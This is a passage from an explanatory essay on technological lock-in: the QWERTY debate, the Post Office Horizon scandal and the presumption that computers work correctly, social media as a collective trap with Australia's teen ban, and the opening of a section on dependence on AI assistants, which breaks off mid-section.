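The letters contain very little else about the layout. Galbraith and Kay think Sholes and Densmore were protecting a trade secret, the principle of putting rare pairs together. Sholes's 1878 patent has a drawing of the QWERTY keyboard but does not claim the layout, which they see as part of the same strategy. This is possible, but we would also expect silence if there was no secret. Sholes might have reached the same arrangement by moving letters whenever they jammed, without stating a rule.

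Galbraith and Kay also argue that QWERTY remains good for typing. Typists are generally faster when they alternate hands, and QWERTY lets them do so for six of the ten most common two-letter combinations and four of the five most common three-letter ones. But these fifteen combinations are a small part of written English, and Galbraith and Kay acknowledge that Dvorak is slightly more efficient according to other research.

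They conclude that QWERTY is not a case of path dependence. In their view, it has lasted because it was a good design and because rival layouts offer too little improvement, if any, to justify a change. The second reason is close to David's explanation. If a slightly better layout isn't worth the trouble of switching, people use QWERTY today partly because others chose it before them. They and David disagree mainly about how much anyone has lost as a result.

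### When persistence does harm

A technology can persist because of its history without harming anyone. Arthur's introductory example is an island where drivers may use either side of the road. Once most drivers keep to one side, the rest have to follow, and chance events early on may decide which side. The drivers are then locked in, but they may have lost nothing, because the other side might have been no better.

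A better alternative may not be worth adopting. Suppose a new technology would benefit each user by $1,000, but only if everyone adopts it, and switching costs each user $300. Everyone would gain $700 by switching together, but anyone who switches alone loses $300, so nobody switches, and the result is harmful lock-in. If switching costs $1,200 instead, people are right to keep what they have, although they might have been better off if their predecessors had chosen differently.

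David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, insists on this separation. He argues that path dependence would matter to economists even if every possible outcome were equally efficient, because it would still affect who gains and how an economy develops. He also thinks critics have misplaced the burden of proof. Where people benefit from each other's choices, economic theory gives no reason to assume that a market will find the best technology, so anyone who claims that it did should provide evidence.

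David is right that QWERTY's survival doesn't prove that it is the best layout. But his earlier claim that it is "the wrong system" also needs evidence. He objects that comparing today's keyboards leaves out what earlier typists lost on earlier machines. A full account would have to include those typists, especially beginners in the 1940s, who could have learned Dvorak without unlearning another layout but would have found few offices with Dvorak typewriters. If Dvorak's advantage was only a few per cent, each of them lost little.

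The keyboard may be a poor guide to larger systems, because a typist with a computer can now change layouts without waiting for anyone else. A railway usually cannot change its track gauge alone. *Path dependence* explains that a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it, so a company that switched to a better one would cut itself off from its neighbours. Arthur thought that freight could also become locked in to road transport. If roads gain an early lead over railways, their costs fall and more customers move to them, while the railways lose traffic and investment.

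Large systems also have owners and governments that can organise a change, whereas typists in the 1890s had nobody to do so. But the owners may prefer to prevent a change. Hughes's momentum depends partly on companies and professions that work to keep a system going, while lock-in can occur even when nobody defends the technology.

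## The Post Office Horizon system: users held to a computer's account

The people who ran Britain's post offices had to use Horizon, the computer system that kept their accounts, whereas typists who dislike QWERTY can give it up. Most were subpostmasters, who contract with the state-owned Post Office to run a branch, often inside their own shop. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office made them repay it, and it prosecuted hundreds of them.

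Horizon grew out of a failed plan in the 1990s by the Post Office, the benefits department and the computer company ICL to pay welfare benefits by card. They gave up the card in 1999, and the Post Office and ICL used the project to automate branches instead, much as Hughes's German chemists had looked for a new use for hydrogenation. Fujitsu, which part-owned ICL and later absorbed it, then ran the system. The rollout began in about September 1999 and finished by early 2002, according to the first volume of the public inquiry's report, Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Before Horizon, subpostmasters kept paper accounts, so they could search their own books for a mistake.

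### From a shortfall to a prosecution

The fullest account of how Horizon constrained its users comes from a case that 555 subpostmasters brought in the High Court. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes how branches balanced their books. Every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the totals. Horizon compared them with the amounts it had calculated from the branch's transactions. If the till held £100 less than Horizon's figure, the system showed a £100 shortfall, whether cash was missing or a software error had inflated the figure.

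The Post Office treated subpostmasters as liable for shortfalls under their contract. If a shortfall was less than £150, they had to make it up by putting their own money in the till. From 2005 they could "settle centrally" larger sums, either by paying over time or by having the Post Office deduct the money from their pay. The branch could not trade in the next period until they had put in the money or settled centrally. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and a Fujitsu witness told the court that the designers had left it out deliberately.

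A subpostmaster who disagreed could phone a helpline, but Horizon kept no record of the dispute. Branches could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and could print them on till rolls. One Post Office witness used the size of a large courtroom to show how long the roll for one busy day would be. The full record of keystrokes was in audit data that the Post Office itself had to request from Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges for such requests.

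The Post Office also relied on Fujitsu to say whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Fraser read thousands of pages of Fujitsu's internal fault reports and found that engineers sometimes ruled out user error, then closed the case with a code that attributed the problem to the user. According to some reports, the Post Office's own auditors had also seen the problem and ruled out user error. So the auditors did not always defer to the computer, but Fujitsu could overrule them.

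In one of these reports, a subpostmaster had sent foreign currency out of his branch, reversed the entry and entered it again. His accounts were then out by £907.97. The helpline passed the problem to Fujitsu, which closed the case as outside its control. The Post Office was still blaming user error at the trial in 2019. Fraser found nothing to justify this explanation and concluded that Horizon had a bug.

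Jo Hamilton, whose case Computer Weekly has reported, ran the shop and post office in South Warnborough, a village in Hampshire. Horizon showed a shortfall of about £2,000, which doubled when she followed the helpline's instructions, and the Post Office took the money from her pay. More shortfalls appeared that she could neither explain nor afford to repay. She began to declare that the accounts balanced, because otherwise she could not open the branch. In 2006 auditors put the total at about £36,000. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence of it. She repaid the money and pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2007, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in April 2021.

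Hamilton's false accounting resulted from the balancing rules. A subpostmaster who thought Horizon was wrong could accept the debt, stop trading, or commit a crime by signing a false statement. The Post Office could therefore get people convicted of dishonesty without showing they had taken anything.

### What the High Court found

The Post Office told the court that Horizon was extremely unlikely to have caused the shortfalls. Its barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to have a bug cause a loss in the branch's accounts, but Fraser disagreed.

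Even if the comparison were accurate, it would not show that a given shortfall was the subpostmaster's fault. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their books one month. Bugs cause shortfalls in ten of them, and theft or human error causes shortfalls in another ten. Bugs have then affected only one branch in a thousand but caused half of the shortfalls. Fraser rightly started from an unexplained shortfall and asked what could have caused it. He found that there was a material risk throughout 2000 to 2017 that Horizon was responsible.

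In *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, Fraser (2019) listed 29 kinds of fault but found that at least five did not affect branch accounts. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting errors in those accounts.

One of the bugs appeared in the autumn of 2005, apparently after a change to the software for postage labels. When a clerk sold several labels at once, Horizon could fail to reset the quantity to one before the customer paid. If a customer bought three labels for £6 and handed over a £10 note, Horizon could multiply the £10 by three and display £24 in change instead of £4. Fujitsu produced a fix within two weeks of the first report, but the fix missed a group of branches, and another branch reported the problem in December.

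This bug caused real losses because the clerk had given the cash to a customer, although the inquiry describes Horizon's losses as illusory. Auditors who counted the till would have found it short, which would have seemed to confirm that the subpostmaster was careless or dishonest.

Fraser also used lottery sales to show that Horizon, not careless subpostmasters, had caused many errors. The lottery terminals belonged to a separate system, and for years their data did not pass automatically to Horizon. The Post Office issued corrections worth £22.8 million for lottery sales in 2007 but less than £1 million in 2012, the year it automated the transfer. This is reasonable evidence, but the total had already fallen to £4.5 million in 2011, so automation cannot explain the whole decline.

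The findings on remote access did more damage to Horizon's value as evidence. Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fraser noted that Fujitsu's witnesses eventually accepted former employee Richard Roll's account of this, and one confirmed that an inserted transaction would look like the subpostmaster's own. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most powerful users before 2009, and until July 2015 it recorded only when they logged on and off. Staff used one powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day.

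This means that an entry in a branch's accounts did not prove that somebody in the branch had made it. It does not show that anyone at Fujitsu stole money, or that a remote change caused any particular shortfall.

Fraser thought the version of Horizon introduced in 2017 was much more reliable than the earlier ones. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has since heard evidence from Fujitsu and current users that casts some doubt on this.

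### The legal presumption about computers

Prosecutors also benefited from a rule of evidence. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer records out of criminal trials unless the party relying on them could show that there was no reasonable ground to think improper use had made them inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records.

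In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended abolishing section 69, and Parliament did so. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

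The change had a sensible purpose. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published by Bentham's Gaze, explains that presumptions save courts the time and expense of proving the obvious, and most computer evidence is not in serious doubt. But the Post Office also had an interest in the outcome. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that the Post Office argued for the change during the Law Commission's consultation. According to the Law Gazette, the concern was that prosecutions might fail merely because evidence did not meet the technical requirements.

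In principle, the presumption is easy to overturn, because a defendant only has to show that the software may not have been working, and then the prosecution must prove that it was. But the evidence that could raise this doubt about Horizon was in Fujitsu's error logs and audit data. Even the 555 claimants, with a large legal team, received about 5,000 of the error records only in September 2019, months after their trial had ended. A subpostmaster defending a criminal charge alone had much less chance of finding them, and in practice had to explain a loss with no means of investigating it.

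The old rule, section 69, may not have protected them. The Post Office could have called Fujitsu employees to testify that Horizon was working, and juries might have believed them. Capture, accounting software that some branches used between 1992 and 2000, may offer a test, because section 69 was still in force then. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* says that a 2024 report by the advisory firm Kroll found Capture was also likely to be faulty. In March 2026 the first Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. If the court finds such convictions unsafe, section 69 evidently did not prevent them.

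The presumption also cannot explain most of the debts. The Post Office held thousands of subpostmasters liable under their contracts but prosecuted only a minority of them.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the legal presumption that computers work correctly. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. Computer evidence is now so common, especially in fraud and sexual offence cases, that a broad rule could slow many trials.

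In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment that would require prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The legal presumption that computers work correctly was still in force when the House of Lords returned to the subject on 10 March. Lord Keen, a Conservative, said the need to remove it was now clear. Lord Arbuthnot, who had met the minister, had the impression that she would act through the rules of criminal procedure rather than legislation.

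In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could point to a glitch without proper access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament. In a case like Horizon, access may matter more than the wording of the presumption. Even if prosecutors had been required to show that Horizon was reliable, Fujitsu could still have vouched for its own system, and a defendant without the error logs would have struggled to contradict it.

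### The public inquiry and redress

The inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees had known before the rollout that Horizon could produce false data. He also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version could go wrong. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" the whole time that version was in use.

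The volume says that courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. Many news reports put the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900, but counts vary. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* gives about 1,000 prosecutions and more than 700 convictions, while the Law Gazette gives more than 900 convictions. Some totals may leave out cases brought by prosecutors other than the Post Office.

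Williams also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of what happened to them, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. At least 59 others had contemplated suicide. The cautious wording is appropriate because an inquiry can rarely establish a single cause for a suicide.

Five more volumes are due, covering how the scandal happened and who was responsible. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said in July 2026 that he would publish them together and was still "some months away" from finishing. He had begun sending warning letters to the people and organisations he intended to criticise, who have a right to reply first. The volumes had not appeared by late November. By then the police had questioned 12 of the 15 suspects they were focusing on. They had earlier aimed to have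 files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028.

By 30 September 2026 the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, an average of roughly £120,000 each, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. They had settled 87% of claims received. In October the government set a deadline of 31 July 2027 for new claims from people with convictions and announced an independent review for people who had accepted a fixed sum and now think it was too low. In June a committee of MPs had urged Fujitsu to make an immediate interim payment, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

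### The system or the people who ran it

One could say that Horizon controlled the subpostmasters. It replaced books they could check with calculations they could not. They had to accept its figures to open for business, and they could not record a disagreement in it. The Post Office did not fully understand the system either, because it needed Fujitsu to diagnose bugs. On this view, the injustice could happen without anyone intending it, because officials, lawyers and juries trusted a computer, as people generally do.

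But each of these constraints also depended on someone's decision, so the distinction between control by a technology and control by its owners matters. Fujitsu's designers could have included a dispute button. The Post Office could have suspended every disputed debt until someone investigated it, which would have done far less harm even with all the bugs still in place.

Under their contract, subpostmasters already had a legal right to dispute Horizon's figures, but the Post Office acted as if they did not. In an earlier judgment in the same case, Fraser ruled that calling the helpline counted as disputing a figure, and that signing a trading statement did not settle the account.

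Mere trust in a computer does not easily explain the Post Office's conduct in July 2016. Paula Vennells, the chief executive, had read a blog post about a convicted subpostmaster and asked for a report that answered it point by point. A senior manager ordered an urgent review, then told the staff to "stand down" later that day. The surviving emails are heavily redacted, and Fraser could think of no justifiable reason for the decision. That same month, the Post Office's board approved a strategy that described its IT as not fit for purpose. Meanwhile, the Post Office's solicitors wrote to the claimants that human error or dishonesty in branches was the most likely cause of the shortfalls.

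The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, has since accepted in a Post Office statement on the inquiry's first volume that "lots of people made choices over two decades". In *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026), the law firm Freeths likewise blames a series of choices, and adds that the Post Office gained millions of pounds from the repayments and did not ask why the numbers failed to add up. Freeths represented the claimants, so it is not neutral, but the documents from 2016 support its main point.

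The Post Office also prosecuted people who used Capture, accounting software that ran from floppy disks rather than on a network like Horizon. If those convictions also prove unsafe, the organisation's habits will look more important than any feature of Horizon.

The evidence favours the view that managers, contracts and courts controlled subpostmasters through the software. But the software also let the Post Office, like Winner's power companies, make claims that the people affected could not check. Managers could hardly have defended hundreds of similar accusations if each had depended on a handwritten ledger that the accused could go through line by line. A historian could measure how much difference the software made by comparing how often the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters before and after 1999, allowing for changes in its policy.

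### How the subpostmasters won

Subpostmasters began to complain almost as soon as Horizon arrived. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them, including Hamilton's, and later that year they formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. Members of Parliament took up their cause. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, the forensic accounting firm investigating the complaints, and ended its mediation scheme, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recounts.

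The claimants went to court in April 2016. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them, and during the Horizon trial it tried to have the judge removed. It lost both main judgments in 2019, about twenty years after the rollout began. Progress sped up after January 2024, when ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the campaign. That May, Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

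Unlike the farmers who adapted their own cars, subpostmasters could do very little alone, because one unexplained shortfall looked like one person's dishonesty or carelessness. When hundreds of people in different places described the same problem, the system they shared became a more likely cause, but the Post Office still rejected their complaints for years. The claimants won in court, which had the power to make the Post Office and Fujitsu hand over internal documents and answer questions about them.

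They cleared their names, but in July 2025, more than five years after the judgment, every branch was still using a version of Horizon. A strategy approved by the board in 2016 had described the Post Office's IT as "expensive and difficult to change".

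## Social media: why users stay on platforms they would rather see gone

Subpostmasters could not open for business without Horizon, but anyone can delete TikTok in a minute. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that people can keep using social media even when it does not make them better off, although economists usually infer a benefit when people keep using a product they are free to drop. They think many users are in a collective trap, in which each person prefers to use a product while others do, yet would prefer that nobody used it. Their evidence comes from American students asked to imagine a whole campus leaving a platform together. Australia has since tried something similar with a law meant to stop all under-16s from holding accounts.

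### How the trap works

Suppose a student is deciding whether to use an app. Her well-being is 0 if nobody at her college uses it, and the other outcomes are better or worse than that:

| | Everyone else uses it | Nobody else uses it |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −4 | 2 |
| She stays off | −10 | 0 |

If everyone else uses an app, a student who joins might be 4 points worse off than if the app didn't exist, perhaps because it takes up her evenings. If she stayed off, she would be 10 points worse off because she would miss the invitations and the jokes, so she joins. She would also use it if nobody else did, since she enjoys the videos a little. If every student has the same preferences, they all use the app, and each is 4 points worse off than if it didn't exist.

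If an economist offered the student money to quit the app, she would want at least 6, the difference between using it (−4) and being the only one left out (−10). The economist might conclude that the app is worth 6 to her. That correctly measures her choice between staying and quitting alone, but she is still 4 worse off than she would be at a college where the app did not exist.

Nobody in this example is addicted or mistaken. It is also not a case of harmful lock-in, because there is no better rival platform that the students are unable to switch to.

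An agreement to quit would not hold, because each student would gain 2 by going back. If an app that nobody else used were instead worth −1 to a student, nobody would want to be the first to return once everyone had left. The students would then need help only with leaving together.

A platform can also become a trap as it grows. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a Brookings policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, describes how this happens. The first people to join like the platform for itself. As more people join, staying off gets worse, and eventually some people join even though they wish the platform had never existed. This gives companies a reason to make life worse for people who do not use their product. For example, iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which may embarrass some Android owners into buying iPhones.

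### What students wanted in return for leaving

The researchers surveyed students at American four-year colleges in the summer of 2023. Their main samples had 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users, and 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps.

The researchers first asked each student how much she would have to be paid to deactivate her own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They found this minimum through a series of choices between keeping the account and leaving it for a given sum. If a student would leave for $60 but not for $40, they recorded her minimum as $50. A computer would then draw an amount at random. If it was more than her minimum, she would leave and receive that amount. Otherwise she would keep her account and get nothing. Exaggerating her minimum therefore could not raise the payment, but it could lose her an offer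 she would have liked.

Next, students said how much they would need to be paid to leave if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to leave for money. This showed how much of the platform's value depended on other people using it.

The last offer covered the accounts of all participating students. One student, chosen at random, would decide whether to keep them active or deactivate them all, including her own. The researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so she did not need to worry about them. If she preferred the shutdown, the researchers offered her money to keep everyone's accounts open. A student who turned down $40 to have the shutdown was in effect willing to pay $40 for it.

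| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | wanted $55 | wanted $47 |
| Leaving when others had been asked to leave too | wanted $39 | wanted $37 |
| Everyone on campus leaving | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure, four weeks of TikTok was worth $55 to the average user, but the same users would have paid an average of $24 to have it shut down across the campus. Together these figures imply that the average user expected to be $79 worse off as the only one without TikTok than on a campus where nobody had it. Students who did not use TikTok were already in roughly that position, and Bursztyn and colleagues found that they would have paid $65 on average for a shutdown. This is close to $79, which makes the account more believable.

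The navigation apps were used to check whether students would pay to shut down just any app. Being without Maps while others have it is inconvenient but hardly humiliating, and students put a positive value on Maps even when the offer covered the whole campus. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram, counting users and non-users together. Students valued Maps less in the campus-wide question than in the individual one, so part of the drop for social media may reflect a dislike of big technology companies or of other people's phone habits. But the drop was significantly larger for Instagram than for Maps.

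### How much the experiment proves

The researchers had told students that they would run a campus-wide shutdown at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students. They never came close to that share, so no shutdown took place. The survey company's panel included, on average, about 7% of the undergraduates at these colleges. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their wording may have come close to deception, but say they saw no other practical way to ask the question.

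Students did not know this, and those in the Instagram survey put the chance of a shutdown at about 45% on average. Students who thought a shutdown more likely were no less eager for it, which suggests that disbelief did not produce the result. Even so, a student's answer would have counted only if the shutdown went ahead and the lottery picked her to decide. A lottery did select students to deactivate their own accounts, so real money was at stake in the $55 answers. The $24 is closer to a careful survey answer, and Bursztyn (2025) describes the experiments as "hypothetical-valuation" surveys in their registry entry.

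The two questions also used different scales. Students could leave on their own for free, so their answers to that question started at $0, while answers about the campus could be negative. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers assigned an extreme value of −$210 to everyone who had asked for nothing to leave on their own. The average was still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

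The sample is a bigger worry. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to take part, and 72% of the users in the final samples were women. People who cannot imagine a month without Instagram probably declined. When the researchers asked some of those who declined, 39% said they would have preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47% of all the Instagram users who began the survey. We cannot tell from the surveys whether this holds for older adults or children.

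Students' stated preferences also did not quite match their choices. While 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a shutdown, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some probably wanted a month off with their friends before returning to it. A shared break seems to appeal in itself, since a quarter of Maps users ranked everyone quitting Maps as their favourite outcome. Among Instagram users, more said they would prefer a world without the platform than would have paid for a shutdown. The median Instagram user wanted $10 to accept a shutdown, so the average of −$6 reflects strong feelings among a minority.

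The experiment is good evidence that many student users would rather their whole campus were off these platforms, and weaker evidence that most would. The result for TikTok depends heavily on whether the campus would be off it for a month or permanently.

### What happened to people who left alone

If people stay on a platform because others use it, leaving on their own should make them worse off. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested this by paying randomly chosen American Facebook users to leave for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news, and reported slightly better well-being than those who stayed. Yet participants had expected leaving to hurt somewhat. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the median price they put on Facebook was $100.

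Larger trials before the 2020 election compared people asked to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people asked to leave for only the first week. The longer break improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Either improvement would move a person at the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

These results fit poorly with the idea of a trap. In the example above, the student who leaves alone falls from −4 to −10, whereas the people in the trials felt a little better. Users may overestimate what they would miss, in which case many could leave without waiting for others. Or mood may be only part of what they care about. Someone may feel calmer without Facebook and still regret missing a friend's news. The trials also lasted only a few weeks, and friends may make an effort to keep a person informed if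 they know she will be back next month.

The students' explanations fit both views. Among users who wished a platform did not exist, the most common reason for still using it was fear of missing out, cited by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok, but 33% of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. When the TikTok group imagined being the only one to leave, 35% expected to feel left out. Another 33% said they would be indifferent and 17% thought it would do them good. These last two answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that their friends keep them on the platform.

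In a separate field experiment reported in *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) attribute about a third of social media use to addiction. A tool that limits screen time may help someone who cannot stop scrolling, but it does not help someone who stays on a platform so that she hears about her friends' parties. Her friends would have to leave too, and none of these trials removed a whole circle of friends.

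### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The regulator, eSafety, listed ten platforms that it thought the law covered, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty. In principle, the law could help children who stay on a platform only because their friends are there, since it applies to all of their friends at once.

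In practice, most of the friends stayed on the platforms. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and about seven in ten of those who had an account beforehand still had one. Use fell even less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because children can watch YouTube or TikTok without logging in. Of all the children surveyed, 13% went from having an account to having none, but only 3% also stopped using the platforms.

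The children had rarely needed to do much to keep their accounts. Half of those who still had accounts said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN, software that can hide which country a user is in. That share could well rise if the platforms start to enforce the rule, since children who still have their accounts have no reason to look for a way round it.

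*Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (Jahangir and Scott, 2026) reports that platforms had removed more than 4.7 million accounts by mid-January. But one child can have several accounts, and some children opened new ones. The regulator also found that platforms had let children repeat the age checks until they passed. Enforcement has since become stricter. Head Topics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year* reports that Meta took down half of those 1.5 million accounts after July, later than any of the surveys described here. Parliament has also doubled the maximum fine, to about A$100 million.

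In a smaller study, University of Newcastle researchers followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and also found little change after three months (University of Newcastle, *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds*, 2026). Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose by 9% among those over 16, according to Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference*. If use among the younger teenagers would otherwise have risen as it did among the older ones, the law may have had a larger effect than the raw fall suggests, but the groups are so small that the differences between them could easily be chance.

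Some children moved to other services, or at least used them more. In the regulator's survey, the share who used messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and daily online gaming rose from 26.4% to 29%. Use of Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. One parent described a daughter who had collected her friends' phone numbers before the ban and set up a WhatsApp group. She and her friends left together, but they moved to another network that a classmate could be left out of.

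The survey found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or general well-being. This is weak evidence on whether leaving together helps, because so few had left the platforms. About 65% of the children said that the law had not affected them at all. The law may have had an unwelcome effect, since among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents were unaware of their use rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

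For the theory, the most interesting change was in children's beliefs about each other. Before the law, 85.1% thought most children their age used social media, and 43.3% thought those without it were missing out. Three months later, the figures were 74% and 36.3%. One teenager reported feeling less left out because more friends were now off social media. A trap would begin to weaken in this way, as staying off becomes easier when others leave. But actual use had barely changed, so eSafety suggests that publicity around the law may have changed these beliefs.

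A loosening of this kind may also have no effect. In the version of the earlier example where an app that nobody else uses is worth −1, if her well-being changes linearly as more of her peers join, using the app is better for her whenever more than one in seven of them use it. A law that reduced use from 86% to 82%, or even to 40%, would not change her choice. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a partly enforced ban could have almost no effect on voluntary use while a well enforced one had a large effect.

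It is also unclear whether Australian children wanted the ban. The American students were adults who would have paid for a shutdown themselves. In Australia, 68% of parents supported the law, but the regulator did not ask children whether they supported it. Before it took effect, 43.8% of the children expected it to harm them and only 19.3% expected it to help them. On average, they thought 13.6 was the right age for an account. One child with a job used Snapchat to swap shifts with colleagues. Even where a trap exists, some users are better off with the platform, and a ban takes it away from them too.

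Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project have asked Australia's High Court to strike down the country's teen social media ban because it limits political communication. The court heard them in early November 2026 and has not yet ruled. The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government* reports that a government lawyer argued the burden on speech was "indirect and modest in extent", partly because children can still see some content without an account. That access may help the government in court, but it also means that a child without an account can still feel drawn to what her friends are watching.

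If the law survives, the regulator plans to keep surveying the same families until late 2027 and to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. The results will be hard to interpret because a child who fights to keep an account probably differs from one who lets it go. Comparing year groups in which nearly everyone lost their accounts with year groups in which only a few did would be more informative. If children stay on a platform because other people use it, those who lost their accounts when most of their classmates did should miss the platform much less than those who were among the few.

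## AI assistants: whether their users become dependent

A student who quits TikTok alone misses what her friends post there, but an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude works just as well if none of her friends use it. A collective trap is therefore unlikely to explain why she keeps using the assistant. If she finds it hard to give up, the more likely reason is that it is useful to her or that using it has changed her.

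People who warn that users are becoming dependent on AI assistants may mean that users prefer to work with AI, that they lose the skill to work without it, that they rely on its judgement instead of their own, or that they cannot stop using it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Someone who likes using a calculator may still be good at arithmetic, and someone who has forgotten long division may never need it.

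### Developers who would rather not work without AI

The best evidence that people prefer to work with AI comes from an experiment by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The experiment was meant to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers, but this preference partly spoiled it. In METR's earlier study, which used data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI. Fortune reports that the 16 developers who took part had expected AI to save them time. The tools have changed so much since then that this result is out of date.

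METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the earlier study. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether to allow AI for each one. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

METR's study randomly decided which tasks developers could use AI for, and many did not want to risk having to work without it. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. Other developers declined to take part at all. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

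Developers held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most, which can make an experiment understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to two hours each. With AI, all ten take 60 hours instead of 100, a saving of 40%. If she withholds four of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 52 hours instead of 60, and the measured saving is only 13%.

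METR's raw estimates were that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) exaggerates when it claims that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part. Most of those who joined were able to do some of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it thinks this contributed to the refusals. If some developers would have accepted the old rate, they were weighing the pay against the inconvenience of working without AI, as people do with any tool they like.

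Another experiment had a similar problem. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. These were online workers, so some may just have wanted to finish quickly.

Programmers also think highly of AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. According to The Next Web, the workers reported that AI had doubled the value of their work. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as the developers' expectations in early 2025 were, but workers can prefer using AI even if they overestimate its benefits.

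How much people use AI can be poor evidence of what they prefer. The Next Web reports that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use because employees were running AI agents excessively to climb it. Those employees may have been responding to their employer rather than to the tool's merits.

### Doctors who had used AI to find growths

Loss of skill is harder to establish, because researchers have to test people without AI after they have got used to it. The most widely discussed study tested doctors this way on colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

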